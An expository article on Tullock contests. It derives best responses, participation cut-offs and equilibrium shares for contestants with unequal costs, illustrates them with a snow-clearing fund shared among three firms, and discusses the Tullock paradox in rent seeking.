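# Tullock Contests With Unequal Costs: Best Responses, Participation and Nash Equilibrium

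## A prize shared in proportion to contributions

A Tullock contest is a game in which several participants pay for contributions and then share a fixed prize in proportion to those contributions. It is named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who set it out in 1980 while studying how much people spend to win favours from government. When participants differ, the questions are how much each will contribute and whether some do better to contribute nothing.

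A city might set aside a fund of 90 for clearing snow and divide it among three firms in proportion to the tonnes each clears. The fund stays at 90 however much they clear. Clearing a tonne costs Firm 1 one unit of money, Firm 2 two units and Firm 3 four.

Suppose Firm 1 clears 12 tonnes and the other two clear 4 each. The total is 20 tonnes, so the city in effect pays 4.5 a tonne. After costs, Firm 1 keeps 42, Firm 2 keeps 10 and Firm 3 keeps 2. All three make a profit, but Firm 2 could make more. If it clears 9 tonnes, the total rises to 25, the payment falls to 3.6 a tonne, and Firm 2 keeps 14.4. The fund is fixed, so Firm 2's extra revenue comes from the other two firms. Firm 1 now collects 43.2, down from 54, and Firm 3, which still clears 4 tonnes, collects 14.4 for work that costs it 16.

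In general, number the participants $i = 1, \dots, n$. If participant $i$ contributes $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit, its payoff is

$$\pi_i = R\,\frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n} - c_i x_i .$$

Here $R$ is the prize, which is 90 in the city's case. The fraction is the participant's share, $\sigma_i$. Its denominator includes $x_i$, so an extra tonne lowers what a firm earns on all the tonnes it was already clearing. The last term is the cost, which the participant bears in full however small its share.

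A participant's best response is the contribution that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others contribute. If its rivals clear 16 tonnes in total, Firm 2's payoff is 10 if it clears 4 tonnes, 14.4 if it clears 9, 14 if it clears 14, and 6 if it clears 24. Its best response is just under 11 tonnes, which gives it a payoff of about 14.7.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of contributions in which every participant is making its best response at once, so that nobody gains by changing its own contribution alone. In symbols, contributions $x_1^*, \dots, x_n^*$ form an equilibrium if, for every participant $i$ and every alternative $x_i \ge 0$,

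$$\pi_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; \pi_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*),$$

where $x_{-i}^*$ stands for everyone else's equilibrium contributions. The equilibrium is "pure" when each participant settles on one definite contribution and nobody randomises. Contributions of 12, 9 and 4 tonnes fail the test: against 21 tonnes from its rivals, Firm 3's best response is to clear less than one tonne. The three firms do have exactly one equilibrium, and finding it takes a rule for who stays out.

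The definition assumes that each participant can work out what the others will do, which in practice means knowing roughly what their costs are. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) defends this assumption for repeated contests with the same participants and public bids, because participants can learn one another's costs from past rounds. The assumption is harder to defend for a one-time contest.

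Firm 2's payoff depends on its rivals' contributions only through their sum $S$, so it doesn't matter whether the other 16 tonnes came from its rivals as 12 and 4 or as 8 and 8. Equivalently, its payoff depends only on its own contribution and the total $Y$, which includes that contribution. Corchón's *The theory of contests* uses the standard name for games in which this holds for every player, aggregative games. This property simplifies the theory because the search for an equilibrium can run over the single number $Y$, even with a thousand participants.

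### Weights, valuations and effective cost

So far a tonne has counted as a tonne whoever clears it. Many contests treat contributions unequally. The city might favour a firm that uses electric trucks, or one lobbyist's hour might carry further than another's. A weight $w_i$ covers such cases by multiplying each unit of $i$'s contribution before the division, so that the share becomes

$$\sigma_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n}.$$

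Weights look like a second source of inequality on top of costs, but a change of variable merges the two. Write $y_i = w_i x_i$ for the weighted contribution, and let $Y$ from here on be the sum of the $y_i$. To supply $y_i$ weighted units a participant needs $x_i = y_i / w_i$ ordinary ones, and these cost it $c_i y_i / w_i$. Substituting both into the payoff gives

$$\pi_i = R\,\frac{y_i}{Y} - k_i y_i, \qquad k_i = \frac{c_i}{w_i}.$$

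This is the original, unweighted game with $k_i$ in place of $c_i$. The effective cost $k_i$ is what $i$ pays to add one weighted unit. Two contests with the same prize and the same effective costs therefore have the same equilibrium shares, even if their costs and weights differ. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) makes the same substitution in reverse, setting every participant's unit cost to one and representing all the differences with an efficiency factor, the inverse of $k_i$.

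Suppose the city counts each of Firm 3's tonnes double. Its cost of 4 per tonne becomes an effective cost of 2, the same as Firm 2's, so in equilibrium the two firms spend the same amount and receive equal shares of the fund. Firm 3 moves half as much snow as Firm 2, because each of its tonnes counts twice. Effective costs determine shares and spending, and a firm's physical contribution is its weighted contribution divided by its weight.

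Differences in how much participants want the prize reduce in the same way. Let participant $i$ value the whole prize at $v_i$, so that its payoff is $v_i \sigma_i - c_i x_i$. Multiplying a payoff by a positive constant changes its units and leaves the ranking of choices alone. Multiply by $R/v_i$ and the payoff turns into

$$R\,\sigma_i - \left(c_i \frac{R}{v_i}\right) x_i ,$$

which is the standard form with $c_i R / v_i$ as the unit cost. If money from the city's fund would unlock a matching grant for Firm 2, making the fund worth 180 to it, Firm 2 behaves exactly as if the fund were worth 90 and its cost per tonne were 1 instead of 2. With weights as well, the effective cost is $k_i = c_i R / (w_i v_i)$. The rescaling preserves decisions but not the size of payoffs, so anyone adding up gains across participants has to convert back first.

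*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) uses this equivalence in a model where a coordinator has several subordinates in a contest against outsiders. The coordinator cannot change the subordinates' costs of contributing, but it can choose how valuable the prize is to each of them. Since participation and equilibrium contributions depend on cost and valuation only through the ratio $c_i/v_i$, raising a subordinate's valuation has the same effect on behaviour as lowering its cost.

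Sometimes a cost that looks like $c_i$ belongs in the valuation. Garimidi and colleagues consider a buyer of computing work with a budget $B$. Suppliers submit bids, and the buyer splits both the work and the budget in proportion to the bids, then deducts each supplier's bid from its payment. A supplier's production cost rises with the share of the work it wins, whereas the snow firms pay for every tonne they clear, regardless of what they earn. The supplier's valuation is therefore $B$ minus the cost of doing the whole job, and its contribution is its bid, which has a unit cost of 1.

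With a budget of 10, a supplier that could do the job for 1 has a valuation of 9, and one that would need 5 has a valuation of 5. Taking $R = B$, their effective costs are about 1.11 and 2. If the buyer raises the budget to 100, the effective costs become about 1.01 and 1.05, so the fivefold difference in production cost has little effect on the contest. A supplier whose production cost exceeds the budget has nothing to gain and does not compete.

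### A share of the prize or a chance of winning it

Everything above treats the prize as something divisible, like money. The same ratio can also be the probability of winning a prize that nobody can divide. On that reading Firm 2, with 9 tonnes out of 25, has a 36 per cent chance of receiving the whole 90 and a 64 per cent chance of receiving nothing. It pays its cost of 18 either way, so its average result is $0.36 \times 72 - 0.64 \times 18 = 14.4$, precisely what it kept when the city shared out the fund. In general, with a probability $\sigma_i$ of winning,

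$$\sigma_i (R - c_i x_i) + (1 - \sigma_i)(-c_i x_i) = R\,\sigma_i - c_i x_i .$$

A participant bears the same cost whether they win or lose, so the average payoff is the average prize minus that cost. In *Contests with general preferences*, Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2016) state that sharing the prize and awarding it by lottery give the same game if participants are risk neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble only by its average payoff, and the cost of contributing is linear. They add that the equivalence fails in all but this simplest setting.

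That is a little stronger than necessary, because the equivalence also holds when cost rises faster than the contribution, provided the payoff is still prize money minus cost. It fails if a participant dislikes risk or values the second half of a shared prize less than the first. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* treats the readings as broadly interchangeable and names a different exception, contests over several rounds in which players can go bankrupt. A firm that has drawn a losing ticket may not have the money to enter again, while a firm with a sure 36 per cent of the fund probably does.

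Both readings are widely used. Cornes and Hartley list lobbying for government favours and patent races among the problems that economists treat as contests for a single winner. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, add Bitcoin mining, where computers compete to solve a puzzle for a fixed reward. Johari and Tsitsiklis, in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, study a divisible prize, the capacity of a network link, which users split in proportion to their bids.

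The ratio holds by construction for the network link and the snow fund, because it is a written rule. Nobody wrote such a rule for lawsuits or lobbying, so the formula there is a guess about how effort turns into success.

The usual defence of the guess is a theorem that Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996. He assumed that any positive contribution brings some chance of winning, that contributing more raises one's own chance and lowers the others', and that participants' names make no difference. He also assumed that the chances stay the same if everyone counts minutes instead of hours, and that when one participant withdraws, the chances of those who remain keep the same ratios. The only formulas that meet these conditions make the chances proportional to $x_i^r$, for some exponent $r$. In 1998 Derek Clark and Christian Riis dropped the condition about names, which allows participants' contributions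 to have different weights.

Plain proportional sharing is the case $r = 1$. Garimidi and colleagues show that under this rule, a supplier in their contest gains nothing by splitting its bid among several false identities, because the pieces together earn exactly what the single bid would have. With an exponent below 1, splitting would earn the supplier more.

Corchón accepts most of Skaperdas's requirements but finds the one about withdrawal debatable, and he gives a sports league as a counterexample. Team 1 always takes more points than Team 2 when they meet. Half of the time, Team 1 loses badly to Team 3, and Team 2 wins the title. Otherwise Team 1 wins it, so the two teams have equal chances. Without Team 3, Team 1 would always win. A third party can therefore change the relative chances of two others without ever having a chance of winning itself, and no proportional formula can represent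 this.

### When nobody contributes

If every contribution is zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero and the formula assigns no payoffs. A game needs a payoff for every combination of choices, so the model needs a convention for this case. The common choice is an equal split, in which each of the $n$ participants receives $1/n$ of the prize or has a $1/n$ chance of winning it. Corchón, Dickson and colleagues, and He and colleagues all use it. Cornes and Hartley assume instead that nobody receives the prize. Another convention, for contests with unequal weights, gives each participant a preassigned fraction that reflects its weight.

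The rule for dividing the fund when nobody works does not affect the equilibrium if at least two participants want the prize. Suppose none of the three firms clears any snow and the city splits the fund equally, 30 each. Any one of them could shovel a single kilogram and collect the entire 90. The gain would be even larger if the city paid nothing when no one worked. So under either rule, it is not an equilibrium for every firm to stay idle. It is also not an equilibrium for only one firm to work, because that firm could halve its effort and still collect everything. At least two firms are therefore active in any equilibrium, so no single firm can bring the total to zero by changing its own effort, and the rule plays no part when it compares its options.

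The rule for dividing the fund when no firm does any work matters if there is only one firm. Under the equal split, a lone firm collects the whole fund without clearing anything. If the city pays only for work, the firm wants to clear the smallest possible positive amount. No such amount exists, so the firm has no best response and the game has no equilibrium.

No rule for dividing the prize when everyone contributes nothing can remove the discontinuity at zero. Shares depend only on proportions, so contributions of 12, 9 and 4 tonnes give the same division as 12, 9 and 4 grams, or any smaller amounts in the same ratio. Every possible division of the prize therefore occurs arbitrarily close to zero. As Corchón points out, a rule that ignored units and was continuous at zero would have to give the same shares everywhere, so contributions would have no effect. The standard theorems that guarantee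 an equilibrium don't apply to the contest, because they require payoffs to vary continuously with the players' choices.

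## Tullock's 1980 contest and the best response to rivals

Tullock's contest grew out of an argument about how much monopoly costs a country. In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger put the loss in the United States at 0.1 per cent of national product. Charles Rowley, in his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), recalls that Tullock instinctively distrusted so low a figure. Harberger had counted only the purchases people give up when a monopolist raises its price. In 1967 Tullock added the money firms spend persuading governments to grant them monopolies. Economists call the extra income from such a privilege a rent, and in 1974 Anne Krueger named its pursuit "rent seeking".

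Nobody had good figures for that spending. Researchers usually got round this by assuming that competition for a rent uses up exactly its value, as Hillman and Samet (1987) describe in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*. If lobbyists together spent only 50 on a licence worth 90, others would join in until no profit remained. The value of the rent would then measure the waste, and researchers wouldn't need to know what each lobbyist had spent. Tullock opens *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2001) by questioning this assumption, on the ground that average and marginal cost may differ.

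Tullock's test case was a small game. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (R is the exponent), Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) describe it as two players bidding for a political favour whose value both know. The higher bidder has a better chance of winning but no guarantee, because the politician may care about things besides money or may be unable to tell exactly who offered more. Tullock made each player's chance of winning proportional to their bid.

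In a follow-up paper, Tullock described the game as a lottery. Players buy as many tickets as they like, and the owner of one ticket drawn at random wins the prize. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019) point out in *That's the ticket* that people most often encounter this contest as a fund-raising raffle.

### The best response

Take one participant and let $S$ be its rivals' total. To keep the formulas short, suppose that all weights are 1, so that the overall total is $Y = x + S$. (With other weights, the same formulas hold for the weighted contribution.) The participant's payoff is

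$$\pi = R\,\frac{x}{x+S} - kx .$$

A small addition to $x$ raises the share at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}\left(\frac{x}{x+S}\right) = \frac{(x+S) - x}{(x+S)^2} = \frac{S}{(x+S)^2}.$$

Multiplying this by the prize gives the marginal gain. It pays to contribute more as long as the marginal gain exceeds the cost of a unit, and to stop where the two are equal:

$$\frac{R\,S}{(x+S)^2} = k .$$

The left side of this first-order condition is $R/Y$ multiplied by $S/Y$. In the snow fund, $R/Y$ is the city's effective payment per tonne, and $S/Y$ is the rivals' share of the tonnage. An extra tonne lowers the rate on all the firm's earlier tonnes, so it adds the rate times the rivals' share to the firm's revenue. When Firm 2 clears 9 tonnes and its rivals clear 16, the rate is 3.6 a tonne, but an extra tonne adds only $3.6 \times 16/25$, or about 2.3, to Firm 2's revenue. That still exceeds its cost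 of 2, so it should clear a little more. Because an extra tonne adds less than the rate, firms can stop adding tonnes while the average tonne is still profitable.

The second derivative of the payoff is $-2RS/(x+S)^3$, which is negative whenever rivals contribute anything. Each further unit therefore brings in less than the one before, the payoff has a single peak, and the first-order condition finds it. (An exponent above one can break this guarantee.) Solving for $x$, and ruling out negative contributions, gives the best response:

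$$x = \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{R\,S}{k}} - S\right\}.$$

Here is what the formula gives for Firm 2, with a prize of 90 and a cost of 2 per tonne:

| Rivals' total | Best response | Share | Prize money | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2/3 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 11.25 | 11.25 | 1/2 | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 1/3 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff in the last column has a formula of its own. Since the share is $1 - S/Y$ and the cost is $kY - kS$,

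$$\pi = R + kS - \left(\frac{RS}{Y} + kY\right).$$

The participant controls only the part in brackets, through its effect on $Y$, and wants to make it as small as possible. The two terms there have the product $RkS$ whatever $Y$ is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. They are equal at $Y = \sqrt{RS/k}$, which is the first-order condition again, and each is then $\sqrt{RkS}$. So the payoff from a best response is

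$$\pi = R + kS - 2\sqrt{RkS} = \left(\sqrt{R} - \sqrt{kS}\right)^2 .$$

The quantity $kS$ is what the rivals' contributions would have cost this participant. As it rises from zero towards $R$, the payoff falls from the whole prize to nothing. Beyond $R$, the participant contributes nothing and earns nothing, so the formula no longer applies, because its square would start to grow again.

### When to stay out

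A participant that has not yet contributed has no earlier units to devalue, so its first unit earns the full going rate. Putting $x = 0$ into the marginal gain gives $R/S$. If that is no higher than $k$, the first unit doesn't cover its cost, and later units would earn even less. The participant therefore stays out when

$$S \ge \frac{R}{k}.$$

Firm 2 stays out once its rivals together clear 45 tonnes, because the city then pays only 2 a tonne, which is Firm 2's cost. Firm 3, with a cost of 4 a tonne, stays out from 22.5 tonnes, and Firm 1, with a cost of 1, stays out from 90.

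A firm's contribution shrinks smoothly to zero as its rivals' total approaches the limit. When rivals clear 21 tonnes, Firm 3's best response is about 0.74 tonnes. When rivals clear 44 tonnes, Firm 2 would clear half a tonne and make a profit of about 0.01. An observer might find it hard to tell a firm that has just dropped out from one that is barely contributing, and the difference in payoff is negligible.

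### Leaders and laggards

Firm 2 clears 10 tonnes against 5 and also against 20, and it clears more than that in between. The slope of the best response is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{R}{kS}} - 1,$$

which is positive while $S$ is below $R/(4k)$ and negative above it. At the peak, the participant's own contribution is $R/(4k)$ as well, so it exactly matches its rivals and takes half the prize. It follows that no best response ever costs more than a quarter of the prize, which for Firm 2 means 22.5 out of 90.

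A participant holds more than half of all contributions to the left of the peak and less than half to the right, so leaders contribute more when their rivals do, while laggards contribute less. If Firm 2's rivals go from clearing 5 tonnes to 8, Firm 2 raises its own contribution from 10 tonnes to about 11. If they go from 20 to 23, it cuts its contribution from 10 to about 9.2.

The marginal gain, $(R/Y)(S/Y)$, explains the difference. Extra tonnes from rivals lower the going rate, $R/Y$, which makes clearing snow less attractive. They also raise the rivals' fraction of the total, $S/Y$, so a further tonne from Firm 2 takes less away from what it earns on its other tonnes. The second effect is larger for a participant with more than half the total. A participant facing very weak rivals has little left to win because it already has nearly the whole prize, which is why Firm 2 would clear only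 6.25 tonnes against 1.25.

The peak matters when some participants move first and others can watch. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) places the peak at a total of half the prize, measured in units that cost 1 each. Two equal participants reach that total, so each is at the peak of its best-response curve. A small change in the first mover's contribution therefore barely changes the second mover's response, and moving first brings no advantage. With three or more equal participants, the total is above half the prize, and an early contribution discourages later participants.

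Cornes and Hartley observe that the hump in the best response also rules out proofs that rely on best responses always moving in the same direction.

### When rivals contribute nothing

The square-root formula wrongly gives a best response of zero at $S = 0$. Like the lone snow firm, the participant then earns $R - kx$ from any positive $x$, and a smaller positive $x$ always earns more, so there is no best response.

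This rarely matters for finding an equilibrium, but it does matter when following participants as they adjust to one another. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, assume that a participant facing idle rivals contributes some small fixed amount. They also suggest adding a small constant $b$ to the denominator of the share, as if a phantom contestant always held $b$ tickets. The participant then faces $S + b$, which is never zero. With $b = 0.05$, Firm 2 would clear 1.45 tonnes when both its rivals were idle.

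Restricting bids to whole units also removes the problem. Chowdhury and colleagues ran laboratory contests for a prize of 160 pence in which participants could bid only whole pence. If the other players all bid nothing, the best response is one penny.

### Equal costs

Suppose now that all $n$ participants have the same effective cost $k$. The first-order condition for each active participant is $S_i = kY^2/R$. The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so all active participants face the same rivals' total and contribute the same amount.

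Nobody stays out. An idle participant's rivals' total is the whole of $Y$, so staying out makes sense only if $Y \ge R/k$. But an active participant faces less than the whole of $Y$, so $kY^2/R < Y$, which means $Y < R/k$. The two conditions contradict each other. All $n$ participants are therefore active, with $Y = nx$ and $S = (n-1)x$, and the first-order condition becomes

$$\frac{R\,(n-1)\,x}{n^2x^2} = k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{R\,(n-1)}{n^2k}.$$

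Together they spend

$$n\,k\,x = R\,\frac{n-1}{n},$$

and each is left with a payoff of $R/n^2$.

If three firms with a cost of 2 compete for the fund of 90, each clears 10 tonnes (the third row of the table). They spend 60 in total, and each makes a profit of 10. With only two such firms, each clears 11.25 tonnes and they spend 45 in total.

The cost $k$ cancels out of the formula for spending. If new equipment halved every firm's cost per tonne, the city would get twice as much snow cleared and the firms would spend the same amount as before.

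The fraction of the prize spent depends only on the number of participants. Two participants spend 50 per cent of the prize, and ten spend 90 per cent (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016, *Where are the Rent Seekers?*). In the four-player contest that Chowdhury and colleagues used, each player bids 30 pence in equilibrium, and together they spend three-quarters of the prize.

The old assumption that rent seekers spend the full value of the rent holds only in the limit of very many participants. With three firms and 30 tonnes, the city pays 3 a tonne for work that costs 2. None of the three wants to clear more, because another tonne would lower the rate on the tonnes it already clears, leaving a marginal gain of only $3 \times 2/3 = 2$. A fourth firm has no existing tonnes, so it would gain by entering at a rate of 3. The same holds for any number of firms $n$, since the rate is always $kn/(n-1)$,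 which is above the cost $k$. With free entry, total spending therefore rises towards the whole prize.

The result depends on the prize being awarded by lottery. Hillman and Samet studied contests in which the biggest spender always wins, and found that total spending equals the prize on average, whether there are two contenders or twenty. In these contests, bidding a penny more than the rival wins the whole prize, so the gain from outbidding doesn't taper off as it does in a lottery.

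### Tullock's paradox

Real rent seekers seem to spend much less than this. According to Hillman and Ursprung, Tullock had concluded as early as 1972 that spending on rent seeking, at least in the United States, was an order of magnitude smaller than the benefits at stake. In the 1980 model, even two equal contestants together spend half the prize, so a small number of competitors cannot explain a tenfold gap. Cornes and Hartley credit John Riley with naming this mismatch the "Tullock paradox."

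Cato Unbound's *The Political Advocacy Paradox* (2013) applies the name to the opposite idea, that strong contestants might together spend more than the prize is worth. Under plain proportional sharing this can't happen in equilibrium, because $(n-1)/n$ is always below one. Baye and colleagues prove that it doesn't happen in equilibrium in two-player contests with higher exponents either.

The usual evidence for the paradox comes from American politics. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) compared political spending with the value of what government hands out and found the spending surprisingly small. They argued that people give to campaigns much as they buy things they enjoy, with little thought of a return. If so, most donations aren't spending in a contest, and the amount people spend to win favours is even smaller.

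Campaign money is only the visible part of the spending, though. Hillman and Ursprung note that politicians who profit from handing out rents have little reason to collect figures on those rents. Researchers have had to rely on indirect signs, such as the number of lawyers, expensive restaurants or golf courses in a capital city. These signs can't show how large the gap is, and some of the missing spending may take forms nobody records.

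Tullock's favourite explanation was that voters punish open handouts, so politicians have to disguise them. Suppose a government wants to reward bus drivers. Voters would notice a pay rise, so it funds nearly empty bus routes instead, which creates jobs for drivers. The drivers gain some amount $R$, and taxpayers lose that amount plus the cost of running buses that nobody needs. Would-be drivers compete only for $R$, so treating the taxpayers' whole loss as the prize overestimates how much lobbying will occur. On this account, a small rent-seeking industry is compatible with a large social cost because the disguise is itself expensive.

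His other explanation was that most lobbying is done by groups, whose members would each like the others to pay. Suppose every member of a group gains $v$ if the group wins, the group contributes $X$ in total, and the other group contributes $S$. The first-order condition sets a member's gain from giving one more unit of money, $vS/(X+S)^2$, equal to its cost of 1. This condition does not depend on the group's size, so a thousand members together give only what one member would have given alone. Hillman and Ursprung show that two such groups, with gains of $v_1$ and $v_2$ per member, spend $v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$ in total. If each group has a thousand members who would gain 90 apiece, the two groups together spend 45 on a prize worth 90,000 to the winners.

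That is more than enough to close a tenfold gap, but it applies only to benefits that every member enjoys whether or not they contributed. If the prize is money, a group can pay more of it to members who contributed more, which restores some of the incentive to contribute. Free riding also doesn't arise when a single company lobbies for its own tax break.

Tullock also suggested that lobbying becomes less effective as its scale grows, and that some people find it distasteful. Hillman and Ursprung accept that his two main explanations hold in democracies but expect them not to hold under autocratic rule, where rulers can openly give favours to individuals and spending should be closer to what the model predicts.

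All these answers assume identical contestants and change something about the prize, the lobbyists or the setting. Cornes and Hartley list other possible answers, including high entry costs and differences among the contestants, since rivals with unequal costs spend a smaller share of the prize than rivals with equal costs.

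## Unequal costs, 1988 to 2002: who takes part and how much they contribute

A contest with equal costs is easy to solve because every participant contributes the same amount, which leaves one unknown. The three snow firms have costs of 1, 2 and 4 per tonne, so their equilibrium has three unknown contributions. Some of these may be zero, and the solution must also determine which.

Economists began to study contests with unequal costs in the late 1980s. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) credits Allard's *Rent-seeking with non-identical players* (1988) with the first rent-seeking game whose players differ. That credit is debatable because Hillman and Riley had already circulated *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* as a working paper in 1987. The published version (1989) studies lobbyists who value the same political prize differently. Stein's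 *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants* (2002) allows any number of contestants to differ in how much they value the prize and how effective their effort is. Both differences can be expressed as differences in effective cost, so the same formulas cover them.

### The cut-off cost

Write $k^*$ for the rate per tonne, $R/Y$, in equilibrium. This is the cut-off cost: a firm whose cost is at or above it stays out. The rivals' fraction of the total is $1-\sigma_i$, so the first-order condition for an active participant becomes

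$$k^*(1-\sigma_i) = k_i, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \sigma_i = 1 - \frac{k_i}{k^*}.$$

The right-hand side is the firm's profit margin. If the city pays 3 a tonne and a firm's cost is 1 a tonne, the firm keeps two-thirds of its revenue as profit, so it must also clear two-thirds of the total. Firms with larger shares have wider margins because clearing an extra tonne reduces their earnings on the tonnes they already clear by more.

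The equation still contains the unknown $k^*$. Cornes and Hartley deal with this by treating the share as a function of the total. Their share function gives the share that is a best response for a participant when the total, including its own contribution, is $Y$:

$$s_i(Y) = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{k_iY}{R}\right\}.$$

In equilibrium, the firms' shares sum to one. At a total of 20 tonnes, the snow firms' share functions give 0.78, 0.56 and 0.11, which add up to 1.44. At 40 tonnes they give 0.56, 0.11 and 0, which add up to 0.67, so neither total is the equilibrium. Only one total makes the shares sum to one, because every positive share falls as $Y$ rises.

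If $m$ participants are active, adding up their shares gives

$$m - \frac{\sum_{\text{active}} k_i}{k^*} = 1 .$$

Solving this gives the whole equilibrium:

$$k^* = \frac{\sum_{\text{active}} k_i}{m-1}, \qquad Y = \frac{R}{k^*}, \qquad \sigma_i = 1 - \frac{k_i}{k^*}, \qquad y_i = \sigma_i Y .$$

The cut-off cost is therefore the average cost of the active participants multiplied by $m/(m-1)$. It is twice the average with two active participants but only 10 per cent above it with eleven, so when many participants are active, none of them can have a cost far above the average.

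Hillman and Long (2017) state the same result in terms of valuations in *Rent Seeking*, with each unit of contribution costing 1. Total outlay is then $(m-1)/m$ times the harmonic mean of the $m$ active contestants' valuations, a formula they credit to Hillman and Riley. A contestant stays out if it values the prize at no more than total outlay.

### Finding the active participants

There is a circle in these formulas. Computing $k^*$ requires a list of the active participants, and the list depends on $k^*$. A short procedure gets around it:

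1. Sort the participants by effective cost, cheapest first.
2. Begin with the two cheapest, for whom $k^* = k_1 + k_2$.
3. If the next participant's cost is below $k^*$, add it and recompute $k^*$. If not, stop.

The procedure would fail if adding somebody could make an earlier entrant want to leave. It can't. When $m$ participants are already in and another joins at cost $k_{m+1}$, the new cut-off is

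$$k^*_{\text{new}} = \frac{(m-1)\,k^*_{\text{old}} + k_{m+1}}{m},$$

a weighted average of the old cut-off and the newcomer's cost. The newcomer's cost is below the old cut-off, so the new cut-off lies between the two. It has fallen, but it is still above the newcomer's cost and so above everybody else's as well. When the procedure stops, everyone on the list has a cost below $k^*$, and everyone off it has a cost of at least $k^*$. Those are exactly the conditions for an equilibrium.

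Díaz-García and colleagues search in the opposite direction. They start with all the participants and drop those with the highest costs until everyone left would contribute in equilibrium. Both searches lead to the same set.

The first two participants are always active, because $k_1 + k_2$ is larger than either cost. A single participant therefore can't drive out everybody else, however efficient it is. If Firm 2's cost were 1,000 a tonne and Firm 1's were 1, Firm 2 would still take part and receive a share of 1/1001.

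Two participants can keep all the others out. Under the procedure, the third contestant joins only if $k_3 < k_1 + k_2$. Otherwise it stays out, and so do all later contestants, because their costs are at least as high.

### The three snow firms

With costs of 1, 2 and 4, the procedure begins with Firms 1 and 2 and a cut-off of 3. Firm 3's cost of 4 is above the cut-off, so it stays out. The total is $90/3 = 30$ tonnes. Firm 1 has a share of $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ and clears 20 tonnes, and Firm 2 has a share of $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$ and clears 10. Firm 1 collects 60 and spends 20, for a payoff of 40. Firm 2 collects 30 and also spends 20, for a payoff of 10.

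The best-response formula confirms that no firm wants to change:

- Firm 1's rivals clear 10 tonnes, and its best response is $\sqrt{90 \times 10 / 1} - 10 = 20$.
- Firm 2's rivals clear 20 tonnes, and its best response is $\sqrt{90 \times 20 / 2} - 20 = 10$.
- Firm 3's rivals clear 30 tonnes. The formula gives $\sqrt{90 \times 30/4} - 30$, which is about $-4$, so its best response is zero.

Including Firm 3 by mistake would make the cut-off $7/2 = 3.5$ and give Firm 3 a negative share of $1 - 4/3.5$, or about $-0.14$. The three shares would still add up to one, so checking only their sum would not reveal the error.

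Now suppose that Firm 3 buys a better plough, which cuts its cost to 2. That is below the cut-off of 3, so it enters. The cut-off becomes $(1 + 2 + 2)/2 = 2.5$ and the total rises to 36 tonnes. Firm 1 clears 21.6 tonnes, a share of 0.6, and Firms 2 and 3 clear 7.2 tonnes each, a share of 0.2 each.

Firm 3's share grows steadily as its cost falls, rather than jumping to 0.2 as soon as it can enter. At a cost of 2.9, its share would be less than 2 per cent.

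### Payoffs, spending and concentration

A participant's payoff is its prize money multiplied by its margin. The prize money is $R\sigma_i$ and the margin is $\sigma_i$, so

$$\pi_i = R\,\sigma_i^2 .$$

Firm 1's payoff of 40 is $90 \times 4/9$, and Firm 2's payoff of 10 is $90 \times 1/9$. Firm 1 has twice Firm 2's share and earns four times as much. When participants value the prize differently, the same formula holds with $v_i$ in place of $R$.

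The payoff formula in the 2026 paper by Díaz-García and colleagues omits one factor of the share. Applied to the snow fund, it would give Firm 2 a payoff of 30, which is its prize money before costs. The error doesn't affect their results about the coordinator, because the coordinator's objective is prize money alone.

Whatever a participant doesn't keep, it has spent, so its spending is $R\sigma_i - R\sigma_i^2 = R\,\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$. With two active participants, one's share is the other's $1-\sigma$, so both always spend the same amount. That is why Firms 1 and 2 each spent 20 in the first example, although one cleared twice as much snow. Adding up over all participants,

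$$\text{total spending} = R\left(1 - \sum_i \sigma_i^2\right).$$

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, which economists and competition authorities use to measure market concentration. It is $1/n$ when $n$ firms have equal shares, and it approaches 1 when one firm has nearly everything. In this contest, the index is the fraction of the prize that participants together keep as profit, and they spend the rest. For firms 1 and 2, the index is $4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9$, so they spend four-ninths of the prize, or 40.

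For $n$ equal participants, the formula reduces to the familiar $(n-1)/n$. For unequal ones, Cornes and Hartley rewrite it so that the effect of inequality stands apart from the effect of numbers:

$$\frac{\text{total spending}}{R} = \frac{m-1}{m} - \sum_{\text{active}} \left(\sigma_i - \frac{1}{m}\right)^2 .$$

Spending therefore never exceeds $(m-1)/m$ of the prize, and it reaches that level only if all $m$ active participants have the same cost. For the snow firms, the first term is $1/2$, and inequality reduces spending by $2 \times (1/6)^2 = 1/18$ of the prize.

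An online platform can use a formula for payoffs to work out which contest would suit each worker best. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, study sites such as Topcoder, where workers choose a contest and then compete in it. In the simplest case, each worker enters one contest and values every contest's reward equally. Thach and colleagues take the workers in order, starting with the one who values the reward most, and place each in the contest that would give them the highest payoff, given who is already there.

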